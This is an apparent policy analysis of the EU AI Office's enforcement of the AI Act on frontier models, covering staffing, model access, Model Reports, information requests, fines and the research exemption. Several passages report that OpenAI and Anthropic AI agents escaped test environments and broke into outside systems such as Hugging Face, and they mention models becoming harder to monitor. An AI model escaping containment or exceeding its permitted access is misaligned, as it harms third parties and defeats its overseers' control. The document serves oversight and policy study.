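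The Office might also need fewer testers of its own if it could use results from the UK AI Security Institute. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two bodies' mandates overlap and sets out four possible levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Sharing results would save effort, but the Office would then depend on tests whose scope a foreign government and the companies had agreed between themselves.

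### Getting access to the models

The AI Office's testers need access to the models they evaluate. Christoph explains that Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model when a provider's documents are not enough or when the Scientific Panel issues an alert. Before August 2026 the Office could only ask for access, but now it can demand it through an API (the interface that software uses to query a model) or through other means, including the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine.

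Anthropic's Mythos models, which have unusually strong hacking abilities, were an early test of how much access EU bodies could get by asking. On 6 May 2026 members of a European Parliament committee debated the danger, and the Danish MEP Christel Schaldemose asked, "Are we capable of defending ourselves?" (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). By June Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But in late July The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

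ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the agency was testing it and said that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted from the June release to selected partners, while BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counted five months of negotiations. The talks must therefore have begun before Mythos 5 came out, when the concern was about an earlier version.

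This resolved the dispute for only one model and one agency. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so its findings can reach the people who enforce the Act. But ENISA specializes in cybersecurity, and its access does not show that the AI Office could test Mythos 5 for biological risk or loss of control.

It is also unclear how much the new powers helped. Access came within six weeks of the date the Commission could first compel it, as one would expect if those powers gave Anthropic a reason to settle. But the talks were already months old, and Anthropic had made its offer to ENISA before the powers existed. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a formal demand. A refusal followed by an Article 92 order would have tested the powers much more clearly.

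Arrangements for deeper access are still being planned. The Commission promised a blueprint for structured access in its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". This gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

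The workshop's questions suggest that the Office has yet to decide, among other things, whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, how long they should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds a provider may redact their findings. Internal models matter because the Act generally exempts testing before release. According to the New York Times analysis that Uuk relayed, this exemption left the law unclear when OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

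The Office is also developing a system for scoring outside evaluators, and presented a draft to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would rate evaluators' qualifications and their independence from the provider's management, money and operations. It may prevent providers from choosing weak or friendly testers, but it will not enlarge the pool of evaluators, which Christoph describes as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

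Model access may also fail to reveal the decisions that matter most. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers decide what "safe" means, which results settle a question and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. An evaluator with full access could repeat a provider's test and get the same result without learning why the provider thought one test was enough. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies easier to compare, though they could learn to fill in the categories with polished answers that reveal little.

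### What the Scientific Panel adds

The Scientific Panel gives the Office 60 outside experts, far more than it could hire quickly at Commission salaries. The Office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. The Panel's alerts can also prompt an evaluation, so the decision to examine a model does not rest entirely with officials who may be short of time or under political pressure. Marcelin notes that the Panel also supports national market surveillance authorities on request, so its members have work other than frontier models.

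If each of the Panel's 60 experts gave ten days a year, the Panel would supply 600 days, or less than three full-time posts at 220 working days each. The Panel is more useful for specialised advice and independent alerts than for routine testing. Its members can examine a closed model in depth only if the provider gives them access or the Commission obtains it for them.

In November 2026, the Panel was still working out its role. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, met the AI Board to explore how the two bodies could work together, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, had held a similar discussion two days earlier with the Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society. The number of alerts the Panel sends, and how fast the Office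 responds, will be better evidence of the Panel's usefulness than the number of its members.

### How others have rated the Office's readiness

The table compares the main published assessments. Pour Demain, a think tank, gave the most specific target for supervisory staff in a report that Christoph summarises. In November 2026 it also wrote an open letter to EU leaders with The Future Society and CeSIA, two other organisations that work on AI safety. Two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Petropoulos and Reddel wrote *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* for the Centre for Future Generations. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* covers the complaint from business.

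| Author | Date | What they rated | Method | Verdict | Author's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and Reddel | apparently 2024 | Scientific talent | Opinion article | The EU must put talent first | Their think tank favours a public European AI laboratory |
| Voss | December 2024 | Staffing | Headcounts compared with the UK's | "Massively understaffed" | MEP who helped negotiate the Act |
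| Nearly 50 chief executives, in Agence Europe | July 2025 | The rules | Open letter | Unclear and overlapping; pause parts for two years | Their companies bear costs under the rules |
| Marcelin | March 2026 | Structure of enforcement | Description of the law and official lists | No overall verdict | Works for Parliament's research service |
| Pour Demain, in Christoph | by May 2026 | Projected staff and budget | Projections set against expected work | Inadequate; at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 | Campaigns for full enforcement |
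| Christoph | May 2026 | Powers and resources | Legal analysis, comparison with other EU laws | Strong powers, too few resources | Researches AI oversight |
| Five MEPs, in The Next Web | May 2026 | Resourcing trend | Letter to the Commission | Out of line with the Office's tasks | Legislators who want the Act enforced |
| Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández | June 2026 | Technical capacity | Staff figures | Mostly technical safety staff, with binding powers from August | Oversees the Office |
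| Martino Lena | November 2026 | View into companies' safety decisions | Argument | Access is necessary but not enough | Proposes a remedy |
| Open letter, in Uuk | November 2026 | Enforcement and verification | Open letter | The EU must build capacity to check providers' claims | Groups that campaign for AI safety |

These assessments are judgements rather than numerical scores, and most are based on headcounts, legal analysis or political experience. Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff and the more than 200 that Voss wanted by the end of 2025 are estimates of how many people the Office needs, and they don't measure how well it performs. The two figures also differ in scope, because Voss's is for the compliance and safety units together, whereas Pour Demain's is for supervising general-purpose models.

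The critics agree, but they are not independent. Voss wrote the earlier article and signed the MEPs' letter, and he told a podcast in the autumn of 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Pour Demain appears twice among them. Risto Uuk, whose newsletter is a main source for the debate, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI and gives money to Transformer's publisher. The New York Times has less of a stake, and its reporters also concluded, after more than 20 interviews, that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

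The open letter makes the most useful criticism because it says what extra capacity is for. It points out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. Hiring more officials would not meet this request unless they could check such claims.

The chief executives objected to the rules themselves, including those for general-purpose models, and argued that these could threaten Europe's position in the AI race. More staff would not remove the cost of complying, but it could reduce uncertainty, because a small office can be slow to explain the law as well as to enforce it. Voss complained in 2024 that companies had waited months for a template on reporting training content, and that the Commission had begun consulting on banned practices only three months before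 those rules applied.

Another criticism concerns how the Commission divides its work. ChatGPT now falls under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, whose analysis of the case Uuk summarises, sees the main remaining gap as institutional and recommends that the two laws' enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. That would cost far less than a large recruitment round.

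### Whether headcount predicts performance

The Digital Services Act offers a rough test of whether an enforcement team needs a large staff to act quickly. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of August 2023, when the main duties of large platforms began. Virkkunen later promised that the enforcement team would reach 200 people by the end of 2025, the size Voss wanted the AI Office to match. The team therefore opened cases quickly before it reached that size, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. Its members also had the advantage of years of experience with EU competition law.

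The AI Office's record is too short to show whether it has the staff, skills and model access it needs. Its total staff grew by roughly two-thirds between December 2024 and June 2026, yet the EU spent five months negotiating for access to Mythos. With a safety unit of about 40 people, the Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Staff shortages did not prevent a prompt start, but they may matter more when the Office has to check the answers.

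A simple calculation separates what extra people can do from what they can't:

tests per year = (testers × working weeks × share of time spent testing) ÷ staff-weeks per test

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the Office had 25 testers who each worked 44 weeks a year and spent 40% of that time testing, and that a thorough test of one model took 40 staff-weeks. The Office could test 11 models a year. Twice as many testers could test 22, but if each test took 80 staff-weeks, they could test only 11. If a provider withheld a model for 90 days after release, testing could not begin until then, however many testers the Office had. A budget increase could therefore pay for more tests, but the Office would need an access agreement to start them sooner.

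Better indicators would measure the work itself:

| Measure | What it would reveal | Public evidence so far | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systemic-risk models officially tested each year | Whether the EU covers the field | ENISA has tested at least Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | A quick check counts as much as a long one |
| Days from release to first official test | How long people use a model before officials examine it | About 90 for Mythos 5, counted from its limited release | A provider can grant early but shallow access |
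| Depth of access | Whether testers can find what a provider missed | The Office is still consulting on employee-like access | Access on paper may not include useful help from staff |
| Months to fill senior technical posts | Whether expert leadership is in place | At least nine for the scientific adviser after applications closed | A fast appointment may be a poor one |

Days to first test is the most useful of these for frontier risk, because a dangerous ability matters from the day people can use it. Ideally the figure would be negative, meaning that testing began before release. A single average would hide differences between companies. If ENISA received one company's models on the day of release and another's after three months, the average would be about 45 days. The Commission could instead publish the figure for each model, with a short description of the access its testers had, without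 revealing what they found.

The count should restart with every major version. A company can improve a model substantially within a few months, so a test of Mythos 5 that began in September becomes less and less useful for judging the model Anthropic offers next. If negotiations for each new version took as long as they did for Mythos 5, the EU could gain access every time and still be testing models the developer had already replaced.

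## Reviewed, returned and revised model reports

Until AI Office staff can test a model, they depend largely on what its provider writes about it. For signatories, the main document is the Model Report. If the Office reads these reports critically and providers change their models in response, those changes could be some of the best evidence that oversight lowers risk, but the exchange is almost entirely private.

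### What a Model Report contains

In the Code, Samwald and colleagues divide the contents into five parts:

| Part | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|
| Description of the model | How the provider built it, what it can do, how people use it, which versions are available, and the principles it should follow |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin the provider allowed, when this reasoning would no longer hold, and how the provider made the decision |
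| Evidence | Risk estimates, all relevant test results and how testers obtained them, safeguards and their limitations, security measures, and development plans for the next six months |
| Outside reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator |
| Changes to the wider risk landscape | For example, a cheaper training method, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow |

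The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office can see what the model did as well as how it scored. If a model behaves dangerously in 5% of runs, five random samples will miss it 77% of the time, while 100 will miss it less than 1% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, and how often it does so would be one sign of how closely it reads the reports.

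The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. A good condition is checkable, such as outside testers getting past a filter in under ten hours. If the provider writes only that circumstances might change, the Office cannot check whether those reasons still hold.

These requirements partly address Martino Lena's complaint that providers need not disclose their safety choices as decisions. Signatories must describe how they decided to proceed and keep a record of their key decisions in case the Office asks for it. But the Code does not specifically require them to explain why they stopped testing when they did.

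Providers must send the Office the report without redactions, except where national security laws that bind them require redactions. An American developer that had tested its model against classified weapons information might therefore have to leave out the most important results.

### When the report arrives and who reads it

If a signatory releases a model on Monday 1 March 2027, its Model Report is due that day, or by 22 March if the Office allows the extra 15 business days for companies acting in good faith. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results, so the Office could have the company's conclusion for up to three weeks before it receives the evidence.

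The provider must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include a new ability, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and a better test that casts doubt on earlier results. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for this. If the provider is deliberately changing a model on the market, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The provider gives the Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, and can again ask for up to 15 business days.

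For its most capable models, a provider must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model on every risk. A missing report on a model released before August 2025 is not necessarily a breach, because the deadline for those models is August 2027.

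Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise AI agents, which act over long periods with little human involvement. A customer can connect a model to new tools the day after the provider finishes its report. The Code requires the provider to update the report after material changes in use, but the provider can do this only if it notices the change.

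The Code names only the AI Office as the recipient of the full report. Providers file it through EU SEND, an EU document channel, according to the European Commission. The Office has now appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, filling the post that was vacant in September 2025, Mätzler reported. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. These channels could matter as much as the adviser, because reviewers can compare a provider's claims with what its employees and customers have seen.

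A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, does not have to send the Office a Model Report in this form. The European Commission expects such companies to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access.

### What the AI Office can send back

People sometimes speak of the Office rejecting a Model Report, but the Code has no approval stage at which it could do so. The nearest equivalents are:

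- a finding of incompleteness, for example because the provider left out the limitations of its safeguards;
- a demand for more evidence, such as more test samples, a detailed description of the safeguards or the record of key decisions;
- a revised risk judgement, in which the provider accepts that a risk is higher than it had claimed, or that its safety margin is too small.

The Office can ask for a revised judgement, but the provider makes it. If the two still disagree, the Commission can use its formal powers.

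The Office could also show disapproval more mildly by insisting that a company with a poor record deliver its next full report by release day. It could do this because a provider can file late only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The earlier deadline would slightly inconvenience the company and give reviewers the evidence up to three weeks sooner.

Good faith also affects how the Office treats early failures. The Commission said it would not necessarily consider signatories to have broken their commitments if they had not implemented everything immediately after signing. An incomplete report from that period may have led to a phone call that left no public record.

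### Which revisions would show lower risk

A hypothetical model can find and exploit flaws in software. Its provider places it in a middle tier for cyber risk because it completed 6 of 40 practice attacks. Under the provider's Framework, the top tier starts at 20 and requires stronger safeguards.

The Office first notices that the results do not identify the version tested. The provider adds the version number, which is a formatting correction unless the version tested was an earlier, weaker model. The Office then asks why the model had only one attempt at each attack. The provider adds a test that allows ten attempts at each, and the model completes 18 attacks.

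That is still below 20, but the Code requires a safety margin to account for capabilities that tests may miss. The provider therefore changes its risk estimate and moves the model to the top tier. It adds a safeguard that detects and blocks attempts to develop attacks. It also restricts the release to vetted security companies for three months, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have the model.

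A simple formula shows how much each change matters:

successful attacks = would-be attackers with access × share who get past the safeguards × share who then succeed

In this invented example, 1,000 would-be attackers have access, 50% of them get past the original safeguards, and 10% of those succeed. The new safeguard cuts the share who get past from 50% to 5%, and the narrower release cuts the number who have access from 1,000 to 20. The table applies each revision separately.

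| Revision | What it shows | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 |
| Corrected formatting | Somebody read the document | 50 |
| Added test | The provider knows more about the danger | 50 |
| Changed risk estimate | The provider accepts that the danger is greater | 50 |
| New safeguard | Misuse is harder | 5 |
| Narrowed release | Fewer people can attempt misuse | 1 |

Correcting the report, adding a test and changing the estimate leave the number of attacks at 50, though the new test and estimate may persuade the provider to act. The new safeguard and the narrowed release together would reduce the number to 0.1, or about one successful attack for every ten such releases. When the three months end and everyone gets access, the number rises to 5, or less if software companies have used the time to fix flaws.

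The ranking can be wrong in some cases. Delaying a release by a week does little if the provider changes nothing else, while a strong safeguard can protect people for as long as the model is available. The formula also leaves out attackers who later learn to bypass the new safeguard or switch to another model.

A delayed release is the hardest revision for the Office to bring about through a Model Report, because the report isn't due until release and comments on it will usually come too late to postpone the launch. If the Office does influence a launch date, it will probably do so through earlier discussions, perhaps about the provider's Framework. Reviewing the Model Report is more likely to lead to tighter access, stronger safeguards or a changed update some weeks after launch.

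Every updated Model Report must include a changelog that gives the date and explains how and why the provider revised the report. This should be the best record of why a provider made a change, but the provider writes the explanation and may prefer to present a change the Office asked for as its own idea. To establish the cause, a reader would need to compare the changelog with the Office's dated comments.

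### What the public can see

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and others who apply the law to protect confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. It also covers information whose release could harm an investigation or national security. The Code applies Article 78 to what signatories send the Office.

There are good reasons for these rules. If a full report on the hypothetical model were published, attackers would learn which safeguards it has and where they are weak, and competitors would learn what the company plans to build over the next six months. But the rules also hide whether the Office found anything wrong.

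The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards, but signatories can remove sensitive details. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

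Many companies already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A detailed system card may tell readers more than the Code's summary would. It can replace the parts of a Model Report that describe the model and its main test results, but the company chooses which results to include. The card need not include random samples, security details, future plans or a full account of the decision to release. The existence of system cards also doesn't show what the Act achieved, because OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, before the EU adopted the law.

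Companies also publish accounts of their own compliance. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. OpenAI's account shows how the company interprets its duties, but not whether the AI Office agrees.

Outsiders can do more where the law requires publication. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a framework for grading the public summaries of training content that the Act requires, including whether the information is clear and comprehensive. Researchers could grade published Model Report summaries similarly, but could not tell whether a vague summary came from a vague report or from heavy editing.

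### No confirmed case so far

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of the AI Office returning a Model Report, or of a provider revising one in response to the Office's comments. The closest public case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Office then sent formal information requests.

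Neither account identifies these documents as Model Reports. The episode does suggest that someone at the Office read what the companies sent and was willing to tell them it was not enough. That is a demand for more evidence, which would not change the number of attacks in the hypothetical case.

The later questions could be more informative. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A Model Report should already cover any loss of legibility in a model's reasoning that makes safeguards less effective. The companies may have left this out, or the Office may have wanted more detail or newer information.

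The incidents may also have required new Model Reports. The Code gives a serious incident or near miss as an example of a reason to update a model's report, even if it involved only a similar model. If an unreleased model escaped from a test, its developer might therefore have to revisit the report on a related model already on the market. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI or Anthropic did so. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December.

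### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has a similar reporting system for large online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including illegal content and harm to elections, children and fundamental rights. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

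Unlike the AI Act, the DSA has a formal procedure for returning a report with criticisms. Each company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so. It must publish its risk assessment, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential details from the public versions.

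The first reports appeared in late 2024, and the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaigning organisations, reviewed them in March 2025. It found that the companies paid too little attention to risks from the design of their services, such as how they recommend content, and gave too little data to show whether their safeguards worked. The coalition favours strict enforcement. It also saw only the public versions, so the full reports may have contained some of the missing data. Even so, its criticism suggests that publication alone does not produce useful evidence.

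*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It examined more than 40 regulatory documents, including the DSA and the AI Act, and found detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but too little guidance on how to carry them out. A company can therefore complete every required section and still leave the reader unable to judge the risk. Auditors may not solve this problem, because DSA audits test legal compliance and do not directly measure harm.

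Two enforcement cases are more encouraging. In April 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching and liking videos. The Commission was concerned that it could be addictive, particularly for children, and opened proceedings because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch. TikTok suspended the programme within days and promised in August to withdraw it permanently from the EU. Because TikTok had a duty to assess risk, the Commission could challenge the feature quickly, without first proving that it had harmed anyone.

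The other case concerned the quality of a report. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general industry information and had not looked closely enough at its own marketplace. The Commission compared the assessment with a mystery shopping exercise, which showed that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. The AI Office could similarly test a model to check whether the provider's report describes it accurately.

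The Digital Services Act's record suggests that reporting duties can change companies' conduct when the regulator has independent evidence or is prepared to act on a missing report. Without either, the duties are more likely to produce paperwork than to change conduct. The comparison with the AI Act is limited because inspectors can order a toy to check it far more easily than they can measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

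### Figures the AI Office could publish

The AI Office could give outsiders a fair idea of its work without releasing any Model Reports. In a hypothetical year, it could announce that it had received 20 reports and asked for more evidence on 12, and that four providers had then added tests, two had raised a risk estimate, one had strengthened a safeguard and none had changed a release. Figures like these would show the effect of oversight better than 20 published summaries would.

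| Figure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, and share filed after release | How often the Office starts without the full evidence | A report filed on time may be poor |
| Median days to the first substantive comment | Whether the Office reads reports while they are current | Staff can send trivial comments quickly |
| Share of reports that led to a request for more evidence | How closely the Office checks | Clearer reports would lower the figure |
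| Revisions of each kind | Whether review changes models or only documents | Providers may have planned the changes already |
| Share of reports with national security redactions | How much the Office cannot see | One redaction may matter more than ten others |

The Office would need to report figures for signatories and other companies separately. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code may receive more requests because it knows less about their methods, so a higher number of requests would not necessarily mean that their models are more dangerous.

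Comparable figures would also require more uniform reports. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) proposed a standard evaluation summary for every Model Report. The summary would state which version of the model the testers used, how much access they had, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they applied and which dangers they covered. Providers could still choose different tests, but reviewers could count, for example, how many had tested the version they sold.

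Even totals could expose a provider because there are so few of them. If the Office announced in October that it had found a cyber risk in one report, readers would look at who had released a model in September. Publishing yearly would help, as would merging any category with fewer than three companies into another. The Office could also wait to publish until the provider had fixed the problem.

The main objection to publication is that it would make providers less candid. A Model Report is most useful when the provider volunteers the weaknesses of its safeguards and the conditions in which its reasoning would fail. If each admission could add to a public count of problems, the provider's lawyers would have a reason to remove it, and the provider might settle difficult points by telephone before writing anything down. The counts could also become targets. A provider might leave an easy mistake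 for the Office to find, and the Office might request small corrections to appear active.

This is a strong argument against publishing the reports in full, but a weaker one against publishing yearly totals. Under the DSA, regulators already receive complete reports, while the public can read edited versions. The AI Office could discourage candour even less by counting only its own requests and the changes that followed, not the weaknesses that companies disclosed themselves. The figures would include a company that left a flaw for the Office to find, but not one that admitted a flaw and fixed it before filing.

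## Information requests, corrective orders and fines

When a provider won't fix or explain a weakness in its model, the Commission can use its formal powers to request information, order corrections or impose fines. The number of these actions is a less informative measure of the Act than it looks, because the easiest orders to issue concern paperwork, and a regulator that companies fear may hardly need to issue any orders. Outsiders are still likely to judge the Act by this number, because formal actions leave more public evidence than comments on a Model Report.

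### From a request to a fine

Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the law doesn't make the Commission go through every step.

| Step | What it requires | Publicly known uses by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | A need to assess compliance, or a substantiated request from the Scientific Panel | Requests to more than 30 companies, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
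| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information from the provider, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | An offer from the provider during a structured dialogue | None |
| Corrective measure (Article 93) | Depends on the measure | None |
| Interim measure (implementing regulation) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, then preliminary findings and a chance to reply | None |

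Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, or for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, so a request alone is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

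Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it does not have to wait for an alert from the Scientific Panel. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and any access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider stop logging what the testers do, since the provider could use the logs to prepare its next model for the testers' questions.

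The Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, access or changes. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on testing, incidents and cybersecurity. The Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model without meeting that condition, but only where this is "necessary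 and appropriate". An order to complete a document therefore needs much less preparation than an order to add a safeguard, so the first corrective measures could easily be about documents.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This power does not appear in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act, so a provider might challenge it in court.

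Sources disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring a request. Christoph puts it at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million for companies that don't answer or that refuse access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling for every breach it lists at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, Christoph's figure would understate the maximum fine by €400 million.

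Fines also take time to impose. The Commission must send preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever it sends a request or invites the company to a structured dialogue, up to a limit of about ten years. The absence of fines in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission will eventually treat companies' conduct that year.

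### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic before it had any powers over them. Officials said in late July that both companies had briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins before the news became public, according to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

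It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), citing Euractiv, describes two sets of requests, one on copyright to more than 30 companies and one on security to selected developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. These accounts are consistent if most companies got basic questions and a few got harder ones.

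The Commission's harder questions were about how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they monitor a model after release, and what they had done about evaluators' safety recommendations. The last of these is the most useful for judging risk, because a full answer would show which known weaknesses a company had not addressed.

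Virkkunen said some developers received no such request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request may therefore be one the Office knows well.

On 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day on loss of control, how far people can still monitor models, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reported. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

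In November the Commission contacted both companies again. It asked about safety practices and monitoring, as well as how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk. Officials still had to ask for these basic facts months after the first briefings, which suggests that neither the companies' voluntary disclosures nor the Act's reporting duty had given the Office a full count.

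On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would mean the Commission considered a fine possible, but would not by itself make any model safer. The Commission can test a model or require changes without opening proceedings. The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November want it to use all of these powers, including evaluations and removal from the market.

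### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic has to address the Act's research exemption, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by the German think tank cep, concludes that OpenAI's case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased, and cep interprets the duty to report serious incidents as tied to market access. Lawyers quoted by Euronews also doubted that the Act covers testing. There is also a policy reason for the exemption, since developers who had to meet every legal duty before an experiment might run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

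The Commission's argument relies on the duties that apply to models already on sale. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks extends to a model's development. A company that sells one model while failing to contain the next might be breaching its duties for the model it sells, particularly if the two share code, staff and security systems. But applying the duty to every experiment on an unreleased successor is a stretch, because Article 2(8) would then exempt very little.

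Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, takes a middle position. It argues that the exemption ends when a model is first deployed, even if only internally. On this view, the Act would apply to a model that a company's own staff already used for their work, but not to one still in testing. The OpenAI case might depend on whether employees were using the model for anything besides tests. For Anthropic, it would matter which Claude models were already on the market when the tests took place, because Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release.

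Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached Hugging Face. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack outsiders.

The companies could also reasonably object to a fine for something they did before the Commission had the power to fine them. They disclosed these incidents in July, when they already had duties under Article 55 but Article 101 did not yet apply. The objection would not apply to a misleading answer to an October request, because that conduct took place after the power began.

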